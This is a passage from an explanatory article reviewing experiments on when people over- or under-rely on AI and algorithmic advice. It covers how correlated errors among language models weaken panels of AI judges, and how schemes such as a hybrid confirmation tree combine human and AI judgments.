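*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people were more willing to use a model when they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted high-school students' scores on a mathematics test and were told that the model missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all, only 32% used it. The share rose to 73% when they could overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, and to 76% when they could adjust every forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

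A second experiment, with 816 people, tested how much control people needed over the model's forecasts to choose the model. Among those who could not change the forecasts, 47% chose it, compared with 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2. People in the last group who chose the model changed its forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

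Being able to override the model made participants' forecasts more accurate, even though they made little use of that power, because they used the model more and it forecast better than they did. In a third experiment, people who had been able to adjust the forecasts were also more likely to choose the model again after learning how well they had done.

The same effect can do harm when the algorithm is poor. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, cite an experiment by Tse and colleagues in which more freedom over the final decision led people to rely too much on an algorithm, even when it performed badly. An organisation that adds an override button to make staff more willing to accept an AI may therefore find that they defer to it more, whether or not its advice is good.

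### When do people prefer the algorithm?

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45% of the way towards it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The pattern was similar when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (37% and 21%) or how attractive one stranger would find another (38% and 26%). The 119 researchers whom Logg and colleagues asked to predict the attraction result expected advice from people to have more influence.

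Logg's and Dietvorst's findings conflict less than they seem to. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and Dietvorst's participants who also had not seen mistakes preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. People's choices also depended on the alternative to the algorithm. Logg and colleagues found that 88% of participants chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's but only 66% chose it over their own, so some apparent distrust of algorithms is confidence in one's own judgment.

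People who prefer algorithmic advice to human advice can still use too little of it. In another of Logg's experiments, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, so participants would have done best to adopt it outright, but they moved their own estimates only 34% of the way toward it.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, tested when people prefer AI to humans and when they prefer humans. They preferred AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they saw it as more capable than humans and thought the task did not require attention to an individual's circumstances. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. This is consistent with the effect of seeing an algorithm make errors, which could make it seem less capable.

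However, the result describes preferences, and a preference for AI is harmful if the AI is worse. The measures of capability and personal attention were also indirect, because a group of coders rated both for each study, according to MIT Sloan. Attitudes may also be shifting. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) conclude in *Not all AI is created equal* that consumers' resistance to AI depends strongly on context, changes rapidly and often reflects the methods researchers use.

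### Why rare errors reduce checking

People can rely too much on a machine without consciously deciding to trust it. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of earlier experiments, proposes that automation complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for people's attention. If the automated system is usually right, checking it rarely reveals an error, while a neglected manual task soon goes wrong. The students in Skitka's flight simulator, for example, had to steer while an automated aid monitored the gauges.

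Checking AI advice less often can be reasonable when the AI is usually right. Suppose a fact-checker needs two minutes to check a recommendation, her checks catch 90% of errors, and each error caught saves her 30 minutes of corrections later. If the AI is right 80% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes of corrections, which is more than the two minutes it takes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, a check saves an average of 1.35 minutes, which is less than it takes, so she stops checking.

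If she never rejects correct advice, her final accuracy is 98% with the worse AI and 95% with the better one. The better AI saves her time overall, but more fake videos reach the public.

Experience also discourages people who start out careful from checking AI advice, because they see little sign that checking is useful. Someone who checks 20 answers from a 95%-accurate AI has a 36% chance of finding no errors. If the AI is 99% accurate, the chance is 82%.

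### Recruiters with a better AI

The HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* describes an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School, who tested whether people put in less effort when their AI is better. He had 181 professional recruiters each review 44 résumés for a software engineering job. He randomly gave them either no AI or one that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application and delegated more than those with the 75% AI. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

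The institute reports that recruiters with the 75% AI outperformed those with the 85% AI. Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out these accuracies from the results in Dell'Acqua's working paper:

| AI advice | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Lower quality | 75% | 75.4% |
| Higher quality | 85% | 74.4% |

The gap between the two groups with AI is only one percentage point. On a different measure, which took confidence into account, the recruiters with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was barely statistically significant. Jason Collins doubts that this result would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the findings on time and effort. The two descriptions of the AI gave different accuracy figures, but one also mentioned "a few mistakes" and the other "some mistakes", so we can't tell which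 words made recruiters relax.

Collins mainly objects that the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI would have done far better by accepting every recommendation. They lost more than 10 points by intervening, so the problem in this experiment was that they relied on the AI too little.

The figures support him. For accuracy to fall from 85% to 74.4% on a yes-or-no decision, the recruiters must have rejected at least one in eight of the AI's correct recommendations, and more if they also caught some of its errors. So they can't have been following the AI blindly, even though they put in less effort. Inattention can evidently lead people to reject correct advice as well as miss errors. The case for keeping recruiters alert is stronger where they know something the AI doesn't, and this task gave them little chance to use such knowledge.

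### Following advice that is plainly wrong

People sometimes follow an AI's wrong answer even when the right one is in front of them, and complacency can't explain this. In *Turning Off Your Better Judgment*, Liel and Zalmanson (2025) had 1,445 online workers classify simple images across four studies. The design came from research on social conformity, or why people go along with a group against their own judgment. The workers could do these tasks perfectly without help, but substantial percentages of them followed the AI's wrong recommendations.

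Liel and Zalmanson attribute part of workers' acceptance of incorrect AI advice to social pressure. Workers may see an AI supplied by their employer as having some authority, and those who felt more uncomfortable disagreeing with it were more likely to conform. The researchers measured this discomfort but did not vary it, so the evidence that it causes conformity is weaker than the evidence that people conformed. Workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had large real-world effects.

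This kind of error is hard to fix by training workers in the task, because they already knew how to do the task but needed to feel free to disagree.

### Losing the option of "I don't know"

A person who doubts an AI's answer and has none of their own can decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when AI advice is available. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always say they didn't know.

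The researchers chose these questions because the AI, StepFun's language model Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. When people weren't paid for accuracy, 27.5% of their answers were right without the AI and 9.2% with it. In the one experiment that measured it, confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

Some experiments also paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one. "I don't know" neither earned nor lost anything. The results of the third study, which reminded people of these stakes before every question, show where the answers went:

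| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People accepted the AI's wrong answers when they didn't know the answer, and also on some questions they would have got right without it. People without AI would have lost about 3 cents over the six questions under the payment rule, and people with AI would have lost about 36 cents.

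Payment raised accuracy among people with AI in all three experiments that tested it, from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. In the first two, people chose whether to consult the AI, and they did so less often when money was at stake. In the third, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so paid people must have rejected it more often. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity. But paid people with AI were still much less accurate than paid people without it, who were right roughly 27% to 33% of the time.

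The AI in these experiments was nearly always wrong, so the figures can't show how AI affects accuracy in general. They also don't show that participants were foolish to follow its advice. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice was too bad for sensible delegation to explain the results, but nobody had told participants how bad it was. Several stronger models answered most of the same questions correctly in many attempts, so someone used to better systems had reason to expect a useful answer. The experiments do show that people had trouble noticing when that expectation was wrong.

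The effect of payment is ambiguous for the same reason. When almost all the advice is wrong, rejecting more of it raises accuracy. Paid participants may have become better at recognising bad answers, or just more suspicious of every answer. An experiment that mixed right and wrong advice could distinguish these explanations.

Shaw and Nave of the Wharton School varied the AI's accuracy without telling participants. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and that payment reduced this pattern but did not eliminate it. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, they accepted wrong answers 80% of the time.

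### How one person can make both errors

People in Logg's experiments moved only about a third of the way towards excellent advice, while people in the film experiments accepted terrible advice almost completely. One likely reason for the difference is that Logg's participants had to give their own estimate first, whereas someone asked about the hairstyle of a minor film character may have no answer to defend.

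The same person can reject correct AI advice and accept incorrect advice on the same day. Imagine a fact-checker who considers herself an expert on political videos but not on wildlife videos. She receives 50 of each, with advice from an AI that is right on 80% of both. She ignores the AI on the political videos and is right 70% of the time, with errors that are independent of the AI's. She accepts all of its advice on the wildlife videos.

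She gets 35 political videos and 40 wildlife videos right, or 75 out of 100. In 12 of her 25 errors, she rejected correct advice about politics. In the other 13, she accepted incorrect advice, mostly about wildlife. She rejects 35% of the incorrect advice and 15% of the correct advice, which is close to the ECG readers' rates. A manager would want her to trust the AI more after looking only at her political work, but less after looking only at her wildlife work.

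Experts may be especially prone to rejecting correct AI advice. Logg and colleagues compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 members of the public on several forecasts, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave less weight than the public to advice from any source, and they were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm.

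### Why changing trust in general is not enough

Telling people to trust AI more or less changes how readily they accept its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. The table shows one fact-checker with three different attitudes towards an AI that is right on 80 of 100 videos. Her ability to tell right advice from wrong, calculated the standard way in signal detection theory, is the same in all three cases.

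| Attitude | Wrong advice rejected (h) | Right advice rejected (f) | Overreliance errors | Underreliance errors | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 30% | 5% | 14 | 4 | 82% |
| Neutral | 50% | 13% | 10 | 10 | 80% |
| Suspicious | 80% | 39% | 4 | 31 | 65% |

As she becomes more suspicious, she accepts less incorrect advice but rejects more correct advice. Here, that adds more errors than it prevents because most of the advice is right. If the AI were right only half the time, the same suspicious attitude would give her 70.5% accuracy and the trusting one 62.5%. It therefore helps to know roughly how accurate an AI is. But no attitude removes both kinds of error, and at her best she beats the AI by only 2 points.

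In a study by Fu and Hanaki, students in Japan estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much came from an AI. They relied more on advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, than on advice from other students. Their estimates improved mainly when they relied on good advice.

To reduce both errors, a remedy has to make people respond differently to right and wrong advice.

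### Explanations

An explanation can help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice if it gives them something to check, such as the steps of a logic puzzle. A wrong answer about a film character's hairstyle gives them nothing to check unless the AI also supplies a picture. Without one, a fluent explanation may make the wrong answer more persuasive.

However, having something to check may not be enough. In the logic puzzle experiment, individuals did barely better than the AI even though it gave explanations, though the experiment had no condition without explanations for comparison.

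Much of the interest in explanations comes from wanting people to use algorithms more. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), for example, notes that people often avoid algorithms they can't understand, even when using them leads to better outcomes, and studies whether transparent models would change that. Greater use is the right goal only if the algorithm is better than its users. A test of whether explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice has to include incorrect advice and report how often people accept it.

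### Confidence displays

The HBS AI Institute suggests designing AI systems to show how confident they are and to flag borderline cases. Suppose an AI judges 100 videos and is right on 57 of the 60 answers it marks "sure" and 23 of the 40 it marks "unsure", for a total of 80. A fact-checker who accepts the sure answers and judges the other 40 videos herself, with 70% accuracy, gets 57 + 28 = 85 right, five more than the AI alone.

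This works only if the labels are informative and she is good at the cases that are difficult for the AI. If the AI were right on 80% of both groups, she would get 48 + 28 = 76, which is worse than always accepting its advice. If she were right on only 55% of the unsure videos, she would get 79.

Language models have often failed the first condition. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research showing that the models tend not to express uncertainty even when they lack the relevant knowledge. A confidence display therefore needs to be checked against how often the AI is right on the kind of question it will face.

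### Feedback

Feedback on an AI's performance can make people trust it too little. In Dietvorst's 2015 experiments, such feedback led people to reject a model that forecast better than they did. They saw each forecast beside the true result, which made the model's errors obvious but did little to help them predict which of its future forecasts would be bad.

Feedback would be more useful if it showed where the AI tends to fail. The HBS AI Institute reports that recruiters with a 75%-accurate AI learned its weaknesses and compensated for them. A better AI's weaknesses are harder to learn because people see fewer of its errors. For example, a random sample of 15 answers from a 95%-accurate AI contains no errors 46% of the time. Trainers could solve this by collecting known errors and showing them alongside similar cases that the AI got right. If they showed only the errors, people might just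 become more suspicious of the AI.

Feedback also can't help people who have stopped paying attention. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* notes that occasionally returning control to the operator can prevent complacency. This keeps people practised and attentive, but they go without the system's help during those periods.

### Answering before seeing the advice

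People may also stay closer to the AI's answer if they see it before giving their own. In the 2016 experiments on algorithm aversion, participants who saw the model's forecast first were about 8 percentiles away from it on average, while those who forecast without seeing it were about 19 percentiles away. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the first group anchored on the model's forecast, meaning they started from it and adjusted too little. Anchoring helped them because the model was better than they were, but it would have hurt them if the model had been worse.

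Answering before they see the AI's advice also helps people decide which cases to check. Suppose a fact-checker is right on 70% of videos and an AI on 80%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 38 of 100 videos, and those 38 will contain 14 of the AI's 20 errors. She can then check those videos instead of all 100. If she usually makes the same mistakes as the AI, she will find fewer of its errors this way.

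There is some evidence that the timing of AI advice matters in medicine. Fu and Hanaki cite a 2025 study by Yin and colleagues in which physicians performed best when they received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, and worst when they received none.

The drawback of answering before seeing the AI's advice is that people become attached to their first answers. Logg's participants all answered first, and they moved only 34% of the way towards advice they should have adopted outright. Answering first protects people best when they have a good chance of being right and are willing to reconsider when the AI disagrees.

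## What happens when everyone in a group consults the same AI?

AI advice can make every member of a group more accurate and still make the group less accurate, as it did for the three fact-checkers who all deferred to the same AI. Larger groups have more accuracy to lose. Five independent fact-checkers who are each right about 70% of videos reach 83.7% accuracy by majority vote. If all five defer to an AI that is right 80% of the time, each improves by 10 percentage points, but the group's accuracy falls to 80%.

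### How many independent judges does a group have?

The size of this loss depends on the error correlation, ρ. If each answer is scored 1 when wrong and 0 when right, ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores. It is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases. For example, two judges who are each wrong 30% of the time would both be wrong on 9% of cases if their errors were independent, and on about 15% if ρ were 0.3.

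A formula from survey statistics turns ρ into an effective number of independent judges. Averaging the errors of m independent judges divides the variance of a single judge's error by m. If there are n judges and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging multiplies the variance by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n instead. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Twenty judges with ρ = 0.3 therefore count as 20/6.7, or about three, independent judges. Recruiting more would hardly help, because m cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 here.

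The next table applies the formula to the five fact-checkers. Each picks a share of the videos at random, without consulting the others, and defers to the 80%-accurate AI on those. She judges the rest herself.

| Share of videos on which each member defers | Each member's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 0 | 5 | 83.7% |
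| 25% | 72.5% | 0.05 | 4.2 | 84.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.21 | 2.7 | 82.6% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 0.52 | 1.6 | 80.5% |
| 100% | 80% | 1 | 1 | 80% |

Deferring to the AI a little helps the group, because it adds the AI's knowledge while members still make mostly different mistakes. As members defer more, their individual judgments keep improving, but the group's decisions get worse.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, found this pattern with real people. AI advice made their answers more accurate but also more alike, and it reduced "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI doesn't. When the researchers used the experimental data to simulate groups, those with AI advice were far less effective than those without it. Personalising the advice worked well for both individuals and groups.

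### Do different AIs make different mistakes?

The fact-checkers could instead each consult a different AI. If the five AIs were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote among members who deferred to them would be right 94.2% of the time. But AI systems tend to fail on the same questions.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models answering four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Consulting several AIs may therefore add less variety as AIs improve.

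In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ, the correlation between judges' errors, for nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Individually they were right 64% to 72% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimated that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had kept their individual error patterns but made their mistakes independently.

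By the same method, groups of ten people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 judges on this and two similar tasks. That comparison may favor people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

More recent models also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but those that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average and often outvoted the others.

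A panel of AI judges can still be useful when their errors are correlated. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth 3.5 independent ones. The 21 AI judges in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, were worth only 2.6, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. Whether a panel beats its best member also depends on how far ahead that member is. In the legal study, the best model was well ahead of the majority, so a group would have done better to find and follow that model.

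### Have AI errors spread to human forecasters?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) examined whether AIs share forecasting errors and whether people have adopted those errors. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all well behind the models of late 2026, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro already knew the answers. The models' average squared errors were between 0.16 and 0.18, compared with 0.08 for the Metaculus community and 0.25 for always answering 50%.

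The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as about 1.2 forecasters. (Spiro's paper gives 1.3.)

The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how much the models share a bias. Spiro defined an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Three forecasters who know nothing and always say 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcome alone determines whether each is too high or too low. Hard questions therefore push the correlation up for any forecasters, human or AI. Spiro compares the 0.77 with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but took that range from earlier research instead of measuring it on these questions.

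Spiro tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors by looking at 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved slightly towards the models' forecasts (r = 0.20), but they also moved towards the truth, as expected when new information arrives. After Spiro allowed for that, the remaining influence of AI was small and could easily have been chance (p = 0.36).

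This is weak evidence that people are unaffected. The analysis had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are experienced, and as a community they were much more accurate than these models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The site also publishes a weighted median of their forecasts, which would hardly change if a minority copied an AI.

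Spiro also compared the topics on which people and AIs overestimated the chance of a "yes". Before ChatGPT, the two patterns were very similar (r = 0.87), and afterwards the resemblance disappeared (r = −0.28). With only five topics, the change could be noise, and it was not significant in Spiro's test. If the early resemblance is real, the models probably learned these errors from what people had written. That would make override less useful, since a person checking an AI's forecast would tend to miss errors they both make.

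### What can a user learn from a panel's votes?

Someone who consults several AIs sees how they voted but not which of them are right. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, worked out what such a person should expect to see. K advisers answer a yes-or-no question independently, each right with probability p and wrong with probability q = 1 − p. The panel is visibly split if at least two advisers take each side. The probability of a split is

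1 − q^(K−1) × (Kp + q) − p^(K−1) × (Kq + p),

where the two subtracted terms cover panels with at most one right answer and panels with at most one wrong answer.

Adding advisers makes the majority more reliable, but it also makes a split more likely. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees a split in 61% of cases.

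If each adviser is right less than 80% of the time, a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority as the number of advisers, K, grows. This first happens with 14 advisers at 70% accuracy and with six at 60%. The threshold is 80% because the chance of a nearly unanimous panel shrinks roughly in proportion to p^K, and the chance of a wrong majority roughly in proportion to (2√(pq))^K, where p is each adviser's accuracy and q = 1 − p. These shrink equally fast when p = 4q, or p = 0.8.

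A user who distrusts every divided panel would therefore reject a lot of good advice, but some caution is sensible when the vote is close. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6.

Unanimous panels can lead people to trust them too much. If five independent advisers, each 70% accurate, all agree, they are right 98.6% of the time. Five equally accurate advisers that always make the same mistakes agree on every question but are right only 70% of the time. The user sees five matching answers in both cases. Kohli's nine models all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent models would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

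### One, three or five AIs

Sasahara and colleagues' analysis is purely mathematical, but Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had earlier tested how people respond to such panels. In *More Isn't Always Better*, they gave 260 people in Japan advice from one, three or five AIs. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. Participants answered first, saw each AI's prediction and explanation, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 64% of the time.

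Accuracy was higher with three AIs than with one in two of the three tasks. On the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, median accuracy was 68% with three and 64% with one. The number of AIs made no significant difference to predictions of reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one in any task.

If the AIs had been independent and each 70% accurate, a majority vote would have been right 78.4% of the time with three AIs and 83.7% with five. But for each task, the decision trees were all trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors were almost certainly correlated. People also didn't always follow the majority.

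People who disagreed with the AI panel's majority were not reliably more likely to switch to its answer when the panel was larger. On the income task, they switched 54% of the time with one AI, 64% with three and 60% with five. How much the AIs agreed mattered much more. With five AIs, people switched 65% to 88% of the time when the panel was unanimous, 38% to 74% when one AI dissented and 21% to 30% when the vote was 3 to 2, depending on the task. After a 3–2 vote, their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

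Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that a single dissenting AI reduces the pressure to conform and helps people keep correct answers. The results with three AIs support this, but they also show a cost:

| Task | Panel of three | Kept a right answer when the majority was wrong | Kept a wrong answer when the majority was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 10% |
| Income | One dissenter | 60% | 54% |
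| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 46% |
| Reoffending | One dissenter | 75% | 69% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 41% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 65% | 63% |

When one AI on the panel dissented, people rejected the majority's advice more often, and the increase was nearly as large for right advice as for wrong advice. This looks mainly like a change in response bias. The change may still be reasonable, because the majority is less likely to be right when the AIs disagree.

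Resisting wrong advice matters even more when a whole group sees the same AI panel. Suppose five colleagues all start with the right answer on an income case, and then see a unanimous panel that is wrong. If each keeps her answer 21% of the time, independently of the others, a majority will keep it only about 7% of the time. If one AI dissents and each colleague keeps her answer 60% of the time, a majority will keep it 68% of the time.

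It's less clear that people felt pressured. Average ratings of pressure from the AIs were between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, and were no higher for larger panels. People who reported more pressure switched significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size, which could be due to chance. Some participants wrote that repeated similar opinions felt pressuring, while others said they had treated the panel as a vote. In a second study, with 88 new participants, giving the three AIs faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance.

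### Groups that mix people and AIs

If AIs make similar mistakes, adding a person to a panel of AIs may help more than adding another AI. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a test of this idea using more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written case descriptions. Medical professionals and five AI models diagnosed the cases separately, and the researchers combined their answers statistically into simulated groups.

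Groups of AIs outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average. But when the AIs failed, people often knew the right diagnosis. Adding one AI to a group of people improved its diagnoses substantially, and so did adding one person to a group of AIs. Groups with several people and several AIs did best. The advantage of mixed groups was clearest for open-ended questions with many possible diagnoses, perhaps because people and AIs seldom make the same mistake when there are many wrong answers to choose from, while right answers always match.

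The professionals worked from text rather than examining patients. They also gave their diagnoses without seeing the AIs' answers, so the study doesn't show that doctors who receive AI advice would do as well.

Mixing people and AIs doesn't always work, and much depends on how the group combines its answers. *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) compared people with 18 language models at telling real news headlines from altered ones. The altered headlines swapped two social groups, such as men and women. The average person was right 55% of the time and the average model 61%, while the best model, GPT-4o, reached 72%. The AIs' errors were much more alike than people's. On a scale where 0 means independent and 1 is the maximum, similarity averaged 0.86 between AIs, 0.39 between people and 0.55 in mixed groups.

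| How groups of eight combined their answers | People only | AIs only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average, AIs picked at random | 61% | 65% | 64% |
| Simple average, AIs with the best test scores | – | 65% | 68% |
| Learned weights, AIs picked at random | 75% | 70% | 78% |
| Learned weights, AIs with the best test scores | – | 75% | 81% |

Mixed groups that used a simple average and randomly picked AIs did slightly worse than AIs alone. Every group that used a simple average did worse than GPT-4o alone. Mixed groups did best when the researchers chose stronger AIs or gave more weight to members who were good at a particular kind of headline. With learned weights, groups of people beat groups of randomly picked AIs, although the average person was less accurate than the average AI.

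The researchers set these weights using other headlines whose answers they already knew. Before a newsroom could do the same, it would need a record of who had been right about what. Without that record, it might do better to follow its best AI.

A weaker member can also improve a group made up only of AIs. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, took panels of the five or seven most accurate models in a pool and replaced one or two members with models ranked 15th or lower. Well-chosen replacements made the panels' errors less alike and raised their accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The researchers needed the right answers to find these replacements, and a weak model picked at random might well have lowered accuracy.

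### Can an override by a less accurate person help?

For the same reason, an override can help a group even when the person overriding is less accurate than the AI. When the five fact-checkers all defer to the AI, the group matches its 80% accuracy. If one or two start judging for themselves, nothing changes, because the rest still outvote them. If three do, the group overrules the AI whenever all three disagree with it, and the group's accuracy rises to 84.7%. If four do, it rises to 86.3%. If all five do, it falls to 83.7%, because the AI no longer has any influence.

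The rule that an override should be right more than half the time applies to the group's final decision, not to each member's disagreement with the AI. Each fact-checker is right 70% of the time alone but only 37% of the time when she disagrees with the AI, so her overrides look like mistakes when judged individually. But when three members judge for themselves and all reject the AI's answer, they are right 76% of the time. If an employer told each of them to stop overriding because of her personal record, the group's accuracy would fall from 84.7% to 80%.

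Part of the value of override is therefore that it keeps the members' errors different. However, the argument has several limits.

When members judge for themselves, the group does worse than the AI if the AI is much more accurate than they are. With three members judging for themselves, the group does better than the AI only if the AI is right less than 92.7% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, those three would lower the group's accuracy to about 94%.

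Members whose errors differ from the AI's also need some skill to help the group. Three members who tossed coins would make errors unrelated to the AI's, but they would lower the group's accuracy from 80% to 72.5%.

The example also assumes that people are as accurate when the AI is wrong as when it is right. If the three members were right 70% of the time overall but only 40% of the time when the AI was wrong, the group would be right only 80.4% of the time. That is a danger if AIs have learned people's mistakes, as Spiro suspects.

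The group must also have a way to use the different answers. If one person makes the final decision alone, colleagues can't outvote her mistakes, so the group gains nothing from an override that is more likely to be wrong than right. The same is true if the group follows whoever objects first.

Finally, the three members in the example judge without the AI's influence, but people who override an AI have usually seen its advice first. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, most participants who were right about someone's income gave up their answer when three AIs disagreed with them. The hybrid confirmation tree in *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) avoids this influence by keeping the human and AI judgments separate.

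## Is it better to review AI advice, or to judge first and settle disagreements afterwards?

People who review AI advice have to solve a case and also decide whether to trust the AI's answer over their own. The hybrid confirmation tree spares them the second task. It has three steps:

1. A person and an AI judge the case separately.
2. If their answers match, that answer is final.
3. If the answers differ, a second person judges the case without AI advice, and that person's answer is final.

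When there are two possible answers and a second person settles disagreements between the first person and the AI, the result is the same as a majority vote among all three. The second person only has to judge the cases where the other two disagree, and at least one person always supports the final answer.

Suppose two fact-checkers are each right about 70% of videos, an AI is right about 80%, and their errors are independent. The first fact-checker and the AI judge every video separately, and the second fact-checker settles their disagreements. The first fact-checker and the AI are both right on 56% of videos and disagree on 38%. The second fact-checker settles 70% of those disagreements correctly, which adds 26.6 points. The total is 82.6%, compared with 80% for the AI alone and 78.4% for three fact-checkers who vote.

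A single fact-checker who reviewed the AI's advice could do equally well, but only if she settled disagreements as well as a colleague with no answer of their own. She would have to give up her answer in 70% of the disagreements where it was wrong and keep it in 70% of those where it was right.

### Ten datasets

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out the decision the tree would have produced. They then compared the tree's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

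| Task | AI accuracy | Cases needing a tiebreaker | Tree's estimated gain over reviewing advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 87% | 49% | 6.7 |
| Predicting rearrest | 67% | 38% | 5.8 |
| Skin cancer (20 dermatologists) | 83% | 35% | 4.7 |
| Spotting deepfake videos | 78% | 42% | 4.6 |
| Skin cancer (109 clinicians) | 80% | 33% | 3.3 |
| Judging political headlines | 52% | 48% | 3.0 |
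| Colonoscopy (experts) | 79% | 20% | 2.2 |
| Positive or negative book reviews | 84% | 22% | 2.2 |
| Colonoscopy (non-experts) | 79% | 25% | 1.1 |
| Positive or negative beer reviews | 84% | 30% | 0.3 |

The tree did better in all ten, although in four of them the range of uncertainty included zero. The paper gives the lowest tiebreaking rate as 22% in one place and as 20%, the rate for expert endoscopists, in another. The colonoscopy data come from the endoscopy study for which Campagner and colleagues put the AI's accuracy at 73%. The two teams may have treated uncertain diagnoses differently.

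The pooled gain was 4.45 percentage points. That figure seems to weight every case equally, so the rearrest study, with 1,983 cases, accounts for more than half of it. The simple average of the ten gains, 3.4 points, is probably a better guide to what the tree would add on a new task.

The tree correctly identified more of the positive cases, such as cancers, in all ten datasets, but more of the negative cases in only five.

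### Who settles the disagreement?

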